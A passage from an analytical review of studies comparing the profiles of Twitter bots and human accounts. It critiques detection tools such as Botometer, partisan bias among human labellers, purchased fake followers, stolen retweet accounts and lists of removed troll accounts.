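As Chu and colleagues would have expected, bots had fewer followers, followed more accounts and had a higher ratio. All three differences are highly significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample this large. The ratios differ by about 7%, which is too little to be of practical use, yet the p-value has 287 zeros after the decimal point. Bulat's sample, by contrast, was too small and uneven to establish even a large gap.

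The bots and humans have similar average ratios despite their different counts because Ng and Carley computed a ratio for each account and averaged those. Dividing the mean number of accounts followed by the mean number of followers instead gives 0.91 for the bots and 0.20 for the humans. An account that follows 100 others and has two followers has a ratio of 50, which adds 5 to the average for a group of ten, whatever the other nine ratios are. Such an average mostly reflects accounts with very few followers, while the mean counts mostly reflect accounts with very many.

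The human average of 4.44 is also far above the 1.5 that counted as a sign of a bot under the US rules. The coronavirus discussion had about 209 million users, while the four political discussions had fewer than 5 million combined. If the overall means pool all the users, they are a poor guide to elections.

Ng and Carley's analysis of bios is easier to use because they give figures for each event. They compared every bio with a list of identities from an American survey, with words such as "man", "son", "fan" and "artist", and counted the accounts that used at least one.

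| | Bots with an identity in the bio | Humans with an identity in the bio |
|---|---|---|
| Asian elections | 13.2% | 17.5% |
| Canadian election 2019 | 29.4% | 38.9% |
| US election 2020 | 20.6% | 12.7% |
| ReOpen America | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Coronavirus | 15.8% | 26.6% |
| *Black Panther* | 22.4% | 29.6% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 21.5% | 29.0% |
| Average | 21.4% | 27.0% |

Humans were more likely than bots to state an identity in six of the seven discussions. In the seventh, about the US election, bots were much more likely to do so. The average weights all seven events equally, including the two films. Across the four political discussions alone, an average of 22.5% of bots and 26.0% of humans stated an identity.

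Suppose that a reader uses the bio to judge whether an account is a bot, and that 20 in every 100 accounts in the discussion are bots. On the overall average, about 16 of the 20 bots and 58 of the 80 humans state no identity in their bios. A bio without an identity therefore raises the chance that the account is a bot from 20% to about 21%, and a bio with one lowers it to about 17%. With the figures for the US election, a stated identity would instead raise the chance to 29%. A reader would therefore need to know which kind of discussion it was to tell whether a stated identity made an account more or less likely to be a bot.

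Ng and Carley also found that bots used fewer different identities than humans (869 against 908) and concentrated on the common ones. The concentration may be real, but the smaller range is weak evidence for it, because the human group was about four times as large and a larger group will use more different words even if its members write in the same way. The list favours English, which may be why so few accounts of either kind in the Asian elections matched it.

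### Retweeted accounts in Japan, 2022–2023

*An Analysis of Socialbots Activities and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (Ippa and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the most detailed look at how follower counts are spread within each group. The study used version 4 of Botometer, with a cut-off of 0.5, to classify accounts in three discussions about the state funeral of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, the local elections of April 2023, and a false story that a baking company was promoting crickets as food to obtain government subsidies. It compared the profiles only of accounts whose posts others had retweeted. This favours bots that people find worth retweeting, so the groups should look more alike than they would among all accounts.

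| | Funeral: bots | Funeral: humans | Elections: bots | Elections: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a profile picture | 90.0% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Has a bio | 80.7% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| More than a year old | 91.2% | 96.5% | 80.5% | 90.5% |
| Follows 10 accounts or fewer | 17.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 followers or fewer | 19.9% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 101 to 1,000 followers | 25.8% | 49.1% | 30.7% | 42.1% |
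| More than 10,000 followers | 7.1% | 3.0% | 13.4% | 8.5% |

Ippa and Hashimoto conclude that the socialbots did not differ significantly from human accounts, but they report no significance test, and their own figures suggest a significant difference. The funeral data contain 19,648 bots and 112,312 humans, and the gap between the shares of each that had a profile picture is about thirty times what chance would typically produce in groups that large. They seem to mean that most bots, like most humans, had a picture and a bio. That is true, and it may matter more to a reader of Twitter than statistical significance.

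A missing picture was still somewhat useful for identifying bots. About 2,000 of the funeral bots and 3,800 of the humans had no picture, so Botometer had labelled about a third of the accounts without one as bots, compared with 15% of all the accounts in the comparison.

In both discussions, bots were over-represented among accounts with ten or fewer followers and among those with more than 10,000, while humans were concentrated in the middle. Looking at only one of these groups would therefore suggest that bots are popular or unpopular, depending on the group. The accounts classified as bots probably include several kinds that have little in common apart from a score above 0.5.

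One of those kinds is easy to identify. In the local elections, 10.6% of the supposed bots were verified, against 2.5% of the humans. All 229 verified accounts among the supposed bots had links to local governments, politicians or the mass media, and Ippa and Hashimoto regard them as false positives. Leaving out verified accounts could reverse the difference in the table. About 290 of the election bots had more than 10,000 followers. In the extreme case, where every verified account in both groups was that large, leaving them all out would reduce the share of accounts with more than 10,000 followers to about 3% of bots and 6% of humans.

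### Followers of Turkish politicians in 2023

The largest collection for account age also comes from Turkey. In *First public dataset to study 2023 Turkish general election*, Najafi, Mugurtay and colleagues (2024) gathered the accounts that followed Turkish politicians and party leaders. Following a politician is weaker participation than posting about an election, so these accounts are not directly comparable with those in Bulat's study. Najafi and colleagues labelled the accounts with BotometerLite, a version of Botometer that needs only the profile and can therefore process millions of accounts.

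They then plotted when the accounts had joined Twitter and report that, since the beginning of 2010, more of the bots than of the humans among these followers had joined on any given day. Bot creation rose before the local elections of 2014 and the general elections of 2015 and 2018, and both groups grew during the pandemic. If the labels are right, bots are not necessarily young, because many of the accounts that operators created shortly before a vote still existed several elections later, when they were older than many human accounts.

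The labels are the weak point, because comparing the profiles of bots and humans is circular again if the classifier labelled the accounts from their profiles alone. Almost 10 million of the followers had never posted a tweet. Najafi and colleagues find this suspicious, and purchased followers do often look that way, but so do people who joined only to read what politicians write. A profile-only classifier has little information to tell the two apart, and if it labels silent readers as bots, the join dates reported for bots will include theirs.

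Najafi and colleagues had stronger evidence in the order in which accounts followed a politician, which Twitter's data preserved. For some politicians, blocks of consecutive followers had joined Twitter within the same narrow period. People who discover a politician independently do not follow in order of account age. The clustering of join dates does not depend on the bot score, but Najafi and colleagues point out that it cannot show who arranged for the followers, since an opponent might buy them to embarrass the politician.

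### False positives and disagreements between tools

When Botometer's makers tested the program on the hand-labelled accounts, it wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots. At that false positive rate, a discussion with no bots would appear to be 15% bots. Ippa and Hashimoto's figure for the funeral was 17.4%. Version 4 had much more training data than the 2017 version and may well make fewer mistakes, so one can't simply subtract 15% from 17.4%, but a share of that size is still weak evidence that bots took part.

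The makers also examined the human accounts that the program mistook for bots. These included unusually active users who retweet a great deal, organisations with several people behind one account, accounts that automatically repost from other platforms, and people who tweet in more than one language. Many such accounts, including those of party offices, newsrooms and devoted campaigners, are more common in political discussions than on Twitter as a whole, and they tend to have larger audiences than other users. Mislabelling them would raise the bots' average follower count, and may explain part of the Turkish result.

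Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on legislators and known bots and concluded that social scientists should be wary of its labels. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots because of their Botometer scores. They reported that they found no social bots among them and that most were ordinary people. They argue that studies of the properties of bots that rely on Botometer have described its false positives. If they are right, the comparisons by Bulat and by Ippa and Hashimoto are mostly between two groups of human accounts.

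The makers of the tools have several answers to these criticisms. They never presented the score as a verdict, and *Online Human-Bot Interactions* describes the range from 0.4 to 0.8 as a grey area where accuracy fell to between 60% and 80%. They added the language-independent score because of the errors with multilingual users. Cresci and colleagues, who objected to tests on famous people's accounts, included one of Botometer's developers. The makers also argue that human inspection is an imperfect standard, because a sophisticated bot can fool the inspector as well as the program. Grimme and colleagues similarly found that automatic detectors could not significantly distinguish their partly human-controlled bots from people.

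That last argument is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't make the profile comparisons more reliable. If neither inspectors nor programs can recognise a convincing bot, then the group labelled "bot" contains unconvincing bots and some misclassified people, while the convincing bots are in the group labelled "human". Comparing the groups then tells us little about bots that are trying to pass as people. Gallwitz and Kreil's result is also hard to reconcile with what the makers found when they inspected accounts by hand, and it may depend partly on Gallwitz and Kreil's own definition, since inspectors looking for accounts that convincingly imitate people would not count a news feed.

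Detection tools also differ in which accounts they label as bots. Martini, Samula and colleagues (2021), in *Bot, or Not?*, applied three detection methods, one of them Botometer, to five political discussions and obtained very different results. Botometer's own estimates also vary with its training data. Its developers ran versions of it on the same 14 million active accounts and estimated that 9% were bots when they trained it only on the honeypot accounts, and up to 15% when they trained it on the hand-labelled ones, a difference of more than 800,000 accounts.

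Ippa and Hashimoto cite work on Japan's 2017 general election that did not use Botometer and found 2,411 bots among 94,451 accounts, or 2.6%. Their own figures for 2022 and 2023 range from 17% to 29%. Bots may have become more common in those years, but the change of method seems at least as likely an explanation. A study of profiles cannot correct for this afterwards, because the extra accounts that one method labels as bots also change the pictures, bios and follower counts attributed to bots.

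### The price of new data

Better labels would require new data, which researchers can no longer collect as they used to. Najafi and colleagues had academic access to Twitter's data, with a limit of 10 million tweets a month, until 22 June 2023, about a month after the Turkish elections. Ng and Carley calculated what it would cost to collect their 5 billion tweets again at X's 2025 prices. The tier for professional users offered 1 million tweets a month for $5,000, so collecting them again would take more than 400 years and cost $25 million.

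Few studies need that many. At the same prices, the 6.5 million tweets of the US election study would cost about $35,000 and take seven months to collect, and Bulat's 1.1 million would cost $10,000. Computing full Botometer scores would require more tweets, because Botometer fetched up to 300 for each account. For the 200,408 accounts that Bulat scored, that could come to 60 million tweets, which would take up to five years and cost up to $300,000. In that time, far more than a quarter of the accounts might disappear.

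A tool that works from profile data alone needs less data, and Najafi and colleagues used one for reasons of scale. But such a tool sorts accounts by their profiles, so its labels are not independent of the profile differences being measured. Researchers can also keep applying an existing classifier to smaller collections. Ng and Carley report that BotHunter labelled about 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, much as it had before, and take this as a sign that the tool still works. It may, but a program that wrongly flags a steady share of people would also produce a steady 20%.

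## Accounts sorted by human judges

Botometer was trained partly on accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand, and researchers usually also test classifiers against human judgments. People can notice things that a program may miss, such as a joke or a reply that fits the conversation. But they also look at the profile, and in a political discussion they may have opinions about the accounts they are judging.

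### A general sample from April 2016

Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, compared accounts that four undergraduate students had labelled as bots or humans. The researchers collected about 65 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over 30 days in April 2016 and recorded 2.9 million accounts. They did not filter by topic, so this was a general sample of Twitter rather than a political one. The journal version, *A Large-scale Behavioural Analysis of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2019), reports that the site the bots linked to most often sold custom T-shirts.

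The stream carried about 1% of all tweets, so accounts that posted more were more likely to appear in it. An account that posted 300 times in the month had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while one that posted ten times had about a 10% chance. Bots tend to post more than people, so the sample probably contains a larger share of bots than Twitter did.

Gilani and colleagues counted an account as a bot if it consistently used automation, even if people also worked on it, so CNN's account was a bot. Four students each judged every account using its Twitter page, creation date, bio, posting frequency, ratio of followers to friends, and a list of the programs that had sent its tweets. They classified 1,525 accounts as bots and 2,010 as humans.

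The students saw the creation date, bio and ratio, so their labels are not independent of those attributes. This circularity is probably milder than under fixed rules, since the students named tweet style and the use of automated programs among the strongest signs.

Papers differ on how far the students agreed. Gilani and colleagues report agreement of 81% to 96% as the share of accounts on which all four students gave the same verdict. Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft's *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* describes the same figures as the average agreement between one student and the final label, which is a much easier standard to meet. Among accounts with about 100,000 followers, two students agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so all four can have agreed on at most about 60% of those accounts. The kappa for this group was 0.46, compared with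 0.85 for the most popular accounts. The students reported that some accounts in the 100,000-follower group seemed to have started as automated and become personal later, or the reverse.

The students' labels agreed with BotOrNot's no more often than chance. BotOrNot flagged 46% of the accounts that the students had called bots and 47% of those they had called human. Gilani and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on rather different bots, and differing definitions of a bot probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. A program trained to recognise spammers is unlikely to flag a television network, but the students had good reason to call one a bot because its tweets came from scheduling software. Profile comparisons based on the two sets of labels would describe very different accounts, though the mismatch does not show which labels were right.

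### Why the accounts were split by follower count

Gilani and colleagues noticed that an account's purpose changes with its popularity, so they drew accounts at random from four narrow bands of follower counts and compared bots with humans within each band. They also wanted enough very popular accounts to analyse. Only 0.003% of the accounts they collected had more than 10 million followers, so a simple random sample of 3,535 would probably have included none.

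| Followers | Bots | Humans | Mean followers per account followed: bots | Mean followers per account followed: humans | Significantly older group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million or more | 24 | 26 | 629,011 | 144,612 | bots |
| 900,000 to 1.1 million | 295 | 450 | 33,062 | 24,623 | neither |
| 90,000 to 110,000 | 707 | 740 | 2,906 | 2,328 | neither |
| 900 to 1,100 | 499 | 794 | 30 | 2 | humans |

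Because of the bands, this sample cannot show whether bots have more or fewer followers than people. In the three lower bands, bots and humans have nearly the same number of followers by design. The sample also has no accounts with fewer than 900 followers, although the median Twitter user in another sample, mentioned earlier, had 266. Gilani and colleagues say that their results apply only to users within the bands.

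The ratios in the table divide followers by accounts followed, so a high ratio means that an account follows few others relative to its followers. In the lowest band, the human average of 2 corresponds to an account that has 1,000 followers and follows 500, and the bot average of 30 to one that follows about 33. The higher ratio for bots is the opposite of what Chu and colleagues expected and of the rule for the US election, which required a bot to follow at least 1.5 accounts for every follower. The gap may exist because many bots in this band were feeds with no reason to follow anyone. The students also thought that many of them belonged to networks of bots that promoted each other, and such bots could supply one another with followers. Gilani and colleagues' partial explanation, that bots follow large numbers of accounts indiscriminately, is less likely because it would lower a bot's ratio.

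These averages, like Ng and Carley's, depend heavily on a few extreme accounts, so the typical bot in the lowest band may have had a ratio well below 30. The difference in ratio was statistically significant only in that band.

The age difference also reverses between bands. Bots were significantly older than humans among accounts with 9 million followers or more, but significantly younger among those with about 1,000. When Gilani and colleagues combined all four bands, the two effects largely cancelled out and the difference was not significant. The lowest band matters most for ordinary users, and its result matches the usual expectation that bots are younger.

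The oldest bot was 3,437 days old and the oldest human account 3,429. Counting back from April 2016, both joined in late 2006, the year Twitter launched, so no account could have been much older. These maximum ages show that automated accounts have existed for almost as long as Twitter, but they don't indicate the typical age of either group.

Age and ratio may also be proxies for popularity. Gilani and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels, and it was right about 86% of the time. Both attributes were among the most useful when they tested it on all the popularity bands together, but not when they looked at each band separately. The evidence is mixed, though, because age was useful again when the classifier labelled a band it had not been trained on.

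### Newsrooms and celebrities

The bots in the top band included CNN, Fox News and MTV, and the humans were mostly celebrities. Both kinds of account posted about 100 times a day, but the humans posted slightly more, with a monthly average of 3,161 posts against 2,852, and retweeted about 1.5 times as often. Both had millions of followers and followed very few accounts.

Newsroom and celebrity accounts look alike because they are run in much the same way. A newsroom uses scheduling software to publish its headlines, and staff answer questions. A celebrity may have a manager who uses similar software to keep the account active and reply to fans. Almost 92% of the people in the whole sample tweeted only from the website or a phone app, but exceptions were particularly common among celebrities.

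In this band, "bot" therefore meant roughly "organisation" and "human" meant "famous person". The organisations' accounts were older because organisations joined Twitter earlier than celebrities, which doesn't help anyone recognise a bot that pretends to be a voter. Politicians and parties raise the same problem in election data, where staff run many of the most popular accounts. The band also has only 50 accounts, so a few different verdicts could change its averages considerably.

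### How experts and software labelled a million accounts

Four students can label only a few thousand accounts in a month, so labelling a million by hand is impractical. For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues used human verdicts on a small sample to label a much larger one automatically. They collected the accounts in early 2022, starting from a machine learning conference's account and moving outwards through followers and followed accounts.

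Feng and colleagues then chose 1,000 of the accounts at random and gave each to five experts, drawn from 17 members of their own research group. The experts could answer "human", "bot" or "not sure", and the majority decided. To label the rest, they combined eight hand-written rules with seven classifiers trained on 800 of the expert-labelled accounts. The rules were based on, for example, spam words in tweets and bios and whether Twitter had verified the account. Three of the classifiers used profile data such as the creation date, the follower count and the length of the name. Feng and colleagues discarded the least certain 40% of each classifier's predictions, then used another program to weigh all the remaining signals against each other and a last classifier to produce the final labels.

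The labels were right for 90.5% of the 200 held-out accounts that experts had labelled. The final dataset has 139,943 bots and 860,057 humans, and if the 200 accounts had a similar mix, a program that called every account human would have been right 86% of the time, only 4.5 percentage points less. If 9.5% of the million labels are wrong, the dataset has 95,000 errors, compared with about 140,000 accounts labelled as bots.

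Feng and colleagues built TwiBot-22 to train and test detection programs. They publish the numbers of accounts and tweets for bots and humans, which work out at about 50 collected tweets per bot and 94 per human. The data include account ages and follower counts, but comparing the two groups' averages would be circular because the automatic labels depend partly on those attributes. The sampling would also distort the comparison, because Feng and colleagues picked accounts with the highest and lowest values of attributes such as follower count, following count and age to make the collection diverse. Almost a tenth of the accounts were verified, a status that very few Twitter users had in 2022.

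### How well people can judge a profile

The students and experts had posts or other data, so their labels do not show how much a person can tell from the profile alone. Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, came closer to testing that. In September 2020 they showed 113 Americans 50 accounts that had taken part in political discussion around the 2018 midterm elections. Participants saw only the picture, banner, name, bio, joining date, follower and following counts, number of tweets and a single tweet.

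Kenny and colleagues used two classifiers, BotHunter and Botometer, to label accounts as bot or human. They chose accounts to which the two classifiers mostly gave nearly the same score, and spread them evenly from almost certainly human to almost certainly automated, so half counted as bots.

Participants still tended to answer "human". The coefficients that Kenny and colleagues report imply that an average participant had about a 24% chance of calling an account a bot if its score was 0, and a 37% chance if its score was 1. If 20 of every 100 accounts in a discussion are bots, and every bot scores 1 and every human scores 0, an account that this participant calls a bot has about a 28% chance of being one, compared with 20% for an account picked at random.

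This measures agreement with two classifiers, which also make mistakes. Later suspensions give their scores some support. About a year after the scoring, Twitter had suspended seven of the 13 accounts with scores above 75% and none of those below 25%. The suspensions do not prove automation, but they suggest that the participants missed real differences between the accounts.

Participants who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from human accounts. Kenny and colleagues suggest that frequent users may become convinced they can recognise bots because nobody tells them when they are wrong. In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (2023), they found that a decision aid and training both improved detection, while a warning alone did not. In an experiment described by Subrahmanian (2026), participants had longer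 to learn, using a social media platform for five days alongside bots that had learned to adapt and evade detection. The experiment compares human judges with AI models and with combinations of the two.

### Taking opponents for bots

Kenny and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to call an account a bot when its politics differed from their own. By their estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in political distance would raise an average participant's chance of wrongly flagging a clearly human account from 24% to about 30%.

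In an experiment with 656 participants, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020, *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*) found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. Conservative profiles were harder to judge overall. A panel of Republicans would therefore leave some conservative bots in the human group, and a panel of Democrats would put some conservative people in the bot group.

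*Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021), by Wischnewski and colleagues, offers weaker evidence that political disagreement affects these judgments. The researchers asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts, which they had invented so that they could control details such as the follower count and the bio. Some accounts looked human, some automated and some ambiguous. Participants could generally tell the human accounts from the automated ones, and political disagreement had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. However, younger participants who spent more time on social media and had come across bots before rated accounts they agreed with as more human and accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like.

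That exception matters because research teams often recruit such people as judges. Gilani et al. and Feng et al. both describe their judges as active Twitter users. The finding is less certain than one from the whole sample would be, but a follow-up by Wischnewski and colleagues had a similar result. Wischnewski's dissertation, *Misinformation on social media* (2022), reports that 223 American Twitter users rated profiles that shared their politics as more human.

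Another possible explanation is that experienced users say "bot" as an insult, without necessarily believing that software wrote the post. If so, the bias would be smaller among judges who are given a definition and asked to apply it. Detection software doesn't necessarily correct the bias. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants mostly used the software to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

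Newer studies have also found partisan bias. Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, surveyed 452 Twitter users, who tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. They then asked 619 people to tell bot profiles from human ones, and participants' partisan leanings explained systematic errors. The participants wanted to avoid interacting with bots, but may fail to do so if they mistake bots for humans. BlueSky Thinking's *Is There a Bot Behind That Tweet?* describes similar research by Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz on single posts, where people more readily attributed opposing views to bots. The bias persisted when participants judged posts that bots or people had actually written.

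### What partisan judges do to a profile comparison

Researchers usually combine several verdicts, which can make the labels more biased than the individual judges. Suppose a discussion has two camps, each with 450 people and 50 bots, and five judges from the first camp label every account by majority vote. Each judge, erring independently, flags 24% of the people and 37% of the bots in their own camp as bots, and 30% of the people and 45% of the bots in the other. Kenny and colleagues' estimates imply these rates for an average political distance and for one a standard deviation greater, respectively.

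| | Judges' own camp | Other camp |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled "bot" | 42 of 450 | 73 of 450 |
| Bots labelled "bot" | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All accounts labelled "bot" | 55 | 93 |

The vote reduces false positives in both camps, but more so in the judges' own. A single judge is 1.25 times as likely to flag a person from the other camp as one from their own, and the panel is about 1.75 times as likely. The researchers would conclude that the other camp used far more bots, although both camps had the same number.

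The profiles would be distorted too. Suppose that accounts in the other camp have 2,000 followers each, perhaps because its members often follow one another, while accounts in the judges' camp have 300. Suppose also that the bots in each camp have as many followers as its people, so that follower counts do not distinguish bots from people. The accounts labelled "bot" would still average about 1,370 followers, and the remaining accounts about 1,110. The same would happen with any other attribute that differs between the camps, such as account age or the words in a bio.

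Real panels may do better than this one. Trained judges who read the posts should make fewer errors than people who see only a profile and one tweet, and their politics may then matter less. Partisan bias can also affect fewer judgments in a general sample like Gilani and colleagues', where many accounts say nothing about politics. But real judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, and if all five distrust the same kind of profile, the vote will remove fewer mistakes. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan and colleagues found that people overestimate how common bots are, and that exposure to bots increases this overestimate. Judges who train on examples of bots could be affected similarly.

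The two coders in the German state election study nearly always agreed, but this doesn't rule out political bias, because two coders with the same leaning could agree just as closely on the same wrong labels. Researchers could check for such bias by having coders from opposing camps judge the same accounts and comparing how often each group labels accounts on each side as bots.

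## Accounts known to be fake from purchases, takedowns and black markets

Some studies label accounts using outside evidence, such as a purchase or a platform's takedown, rather than how the profiles look. If bought accounts have few followers, that is a finding about what sellers offer, whereas the rules used for the 2016 US election partly produced this pattern by the way they sorted accounts.

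### Fake followers bought in 2013

In 2012 and 2013 the press questioned the follower counts of several politicians, including the US candidate Mitt Romney, whose account suddenly gained many followers during the 2012 campaign. Bloggers and marketing firms published untested rules for spotting fake followers. In *Fame for sale*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015) tested these rules on accounts they had bought.

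In April 2013, Cresci and colleagues ordered 1,000 followers from each of three websites, at $13 to $19 per thousand. Two sellers delivered more than promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost immediately, which left 3,351 fake accounts. For most tests, the researchers drew 1,950 of these at random to match 1,950 humans. The humans were 469 volunteers who had solved a CAPTCHA and 1,481 people who had used the hashtag of the 2013 Italian election and whom two sociologists had checked by hand.

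| | Mean followers | Mean accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake followers | 18 | 451 |
| Humans | 916 | 466 |

The fakes followed about as many accounts as the humans did but had almost no followers. The average fake from one seller followed 216 accounts and the average fake from another followed 864, but all three sellers' accounts followed between 21 and 26 others for every follower they had.

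According to one blogger's rule, a bot follows about 100 accounts for every follower it has. A marketing company set the threshold at 50 accounts per follower, and an Italian analyst who had examined the followers of Mitt Romney and Barack Obama set it at 2. The shares below are calculated from the scores that Cresci and colleagues report for each rule.

| An account counts as fake if, for each follower, it follows | Fakes caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
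|---|---|---|
| more than 2 accounts | 99.8% | 56% |
| at least 50 accounts | 16% | under 0.1% |
| about 100 accounts | about 8% | almost none |

The 100-to-1 rule misses fakes because the sellers' accounts had a few followers each. A fake that follows 451 others would need four or fewer followers to meet it. The 2-to-1 rule wrongly flags many ordinary people, because they follow twice as many accounts as follow them. The median user in the general Twitter sample described earlier had a ratio of about 1.9.

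Profile pictures did not help identify the fakes. Only two of the 1,950 fakes had no picture, compared with 19 of the humans, and a rule based on duplicate pictures was right 47% of the time, worse than random guessing. The humans were also more likely to leave their location blank (33%, compared with 17% of the fakes).

Bios seem to have distinguished fakes from humans better, because 32% of the fakes had none, against 7% of the humans. The fakes were identified by purchase, regardless of their profiles, but the sociologists had discarded election accounts without a bio or a picture, so the human labels depended partly on profiles. If every remaining election account therefore had a bio, the roughly 144 humans without one were all volunteers, and they made up 31% of the volunteers. A missing bio would then be about as common among the volunteers, who weren't selected for having one, as among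 the fakes.

The best profile rule in the test was to label any account with fewer than 30 followers as fake. It caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 19% of the humans. The rule works well when half the accounts are fake, as in the test sample, but Twitter estimated in 2013 that false or spam accounts were less than 5% of its monthly active users. If 5% of accounts were fake, the rule would flag about 48 fakes and 180 people in every 1,000 accounts. Nearly four in five flagged accounts would then belong to people, many of them presumably newcomers.

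Adding up many rules did not help. The Italian analyst's method gave an account points for 22 signs that it was human, such as having a name, a picture and a bio, but it classed 2,889 of the 3,351 fakes as human.

Classifiers that learned their own thresholds did far better. A random forest that used only profile attributes correctly classified about 98.7% of accounts from the same sample. The most useful attribute was the number of accounts followed divided by the square of the follower count, which makes small accounts stand out. An account that follows 20 others and has 10 followers scores 0.2, while one that follows 2,000 and has 1,000 followers scores 0.002, although both follow twice as many accounts as follow them. Account age was the second most useful attribute, but Cresci and colleagues do not give the average ages.

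The follower count on its own ranked last of 19 attributes, even though the 30-follower rule had been the best single profile rule. The ranking measured how much the classifiers' performance dropped without each attribute, and four of the other attributes already included the follower count.

### Retweet accounts made in bulk or stolen

Unlike fake followers, accounts that sell retweets have to post, and customers might care whether their profiles look real. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) studied such accounts using data from an earlier experiment by Golbeck, who had opened an account with no followers, published 18 deliberately dull tweets and bought 100 retweets for each. Hardly anyone would have retweeted them for free, so the accounts that retweeted them almost certainly belonged to the sellers.

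Three and a half years later, 862 of these accounts were still on Twitter. Elmas and colleagues added accounts that had retweeted the same posts as the sellers' accounts. Some of the added accounts could have belonged to genuine fans, so the researchers kept only the 5,332 that Twitter had since suspended.

| | Surviving accounts (862) | Suspended accounts (5,332) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined Twitter | mostly 2009 to 2013 | 70% on 18–21 October 2013 |
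| Mass retweeting under way | from March 2017 | by April 2015 |
| More followers than accounts followed | 24% | 57% |
| Probable origin | stolen from people | made in bulk |

Neither group fits the belief that bot accounts are new. The accounts made in October 2013 were about 18 months old when they became busy, and almost four years old when most of them stopped in the autumn of 2017. An account's joining date looks suspicious only when compared with the others, because 3,750 accounts selling the same service joined in the same four days.

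Elmas and colleagues think the operators probably held the accounts back to avoid suspicion. That is plausible for the bulk-made accounts, but the delay for the stolen ones may just be the time when their owners were using them.

The follower figures are also unusual for bots. More than half of the suspended accounts had over 100 followers, yet Elmas and colleagues found no retweet bot that followed another. The source of these followers is unclear, but they could be other purchased accounts or people who follow back. About a quarter of the surviving accounts had more followers than accounts they followed, the same share as in the general sample of Twitter users.

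One would expect that match if the surviving accounts had belonged to people. The most direct evidence is that 33 of their users tweeted that someone had hacked their accounts. Some complained about retweets they couldn't remove, and one changed the account's name to "hacked" and used the bio to direct friends to a new account. For the other 829, theft is a reasonable inference from the scattered joining dates and a change in what the accounts posted in their own words, though some owners may have given access willingly, for example by signing up for an app.

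A thief who obtains a password takes over a complete profile. The joining date cannot be changed, the followers remain until they choose to unfollow, and a real person chose the picture and bio. Elmas and colleagues wrote that the bots appeared to emulate humans because they had been human accounts. A buyer of a resold account gets the same advantages and can also replace the picture and name. In August 2017, DFRLab reported that somebody had revived two long-dormant accounts, each with a little over 1,000 followers, and given them photographs of two DFRLab staff members. Such an account combines one person's joining date and followers with another person's photograph, and someone else runs it.

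The theft was also temporary. In the surviving group, 94% of the accounts were active between March and August 2017, but the number active fell from 379 on 25 August to 17 the next day. Elmas and colleagues suspect that Twitter had locked the accounts without suspending them, perhaps by asking for a phone number. They collected the surviving accounts' profiles in October 2020, when most had been idle for three years, so the follower counts may differ somewhat from those of 2017.

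### Russian trolls and the removed-account lists

In late 2017 the US Congress published a list of about 2,700 accounts that Twitter had suspended for their links to the Internet Research Agency. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *Disinformation Warfare*, found tweets by about 1,000 of them from January 2016 to September 2017 and compared them with 1,000 random users who tweeted about as often.

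| | Trolls | Random users |
|---|---|---|
| Mean followers | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| Mean accounts followed | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Mean followers gained over the period | 2,065 | 425 |
| Mean rise in accounts followed | 1,225 | 133 |
| Changed their screen name | 9% | 19% |

Of the listed troll accounts, 71% had joined before 2016, although there were bursts of new ones near political events, including 24 on a single day shortly before the Republican convention in July 2016. The trolls had fewer followers than the random users but gained almost five times as many as those users did during the period. They also followed many more people than before, as one would expect if their operators were trying to build an audience by getting follows in return.

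Zannettou and colleagues counted followers at the time of each tweet, so an account that tweeted 200 times counts 200 times in the means. They also chose random users who were as active as the trolls, which is why those users' average of 25,000 followers is so far above that of a typical user.

Many trolls posed as local or national news outlets. The word "news" appeared in 10.7% of their bios, and "follow me" in nearly 8%. About 10% described themselves as Trump supporters. One account presented itself as a source of American news in May 2016, as a group of African Americans for Trump in September, and by August 2017 claimed to be a patriotic Texan. It kept its followers through these changes, and their number grew from 1,200 to nearly 9,000 over 11 months. Random users changed their names about twice as often as the trolls did, so a name change is not a sign of a troll.

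Averages over a list of removed accounts are also a poor guide to the accounts that people saw. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, searched 43.7 million tweets about the 2016 election for the accounts on the list and found only 221. Three of these received over 89% of all the retweets the trolls got. The most successful, TEN_GOP, posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and attracted more than 100,000 followers. Anyone studying how influential trolls present themselves would have three profiles to examine, and the average over the other accounts would be mostly noise.

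### Trolls, socialbots and humans in one comparison

In *Investigating the difference between trolls, social bots, and humans on Twitter*, Mazza, Avvenuti and colleagues compared 31,013 trolls, 32,742 socialbots and 27,877 humans. The trolls came from Twitter's published removals, which covered operations in Iran, Saudi Arabia, China, Russia and elsewhere. The socialbots and humans came from datasets that other researchers had labelled.

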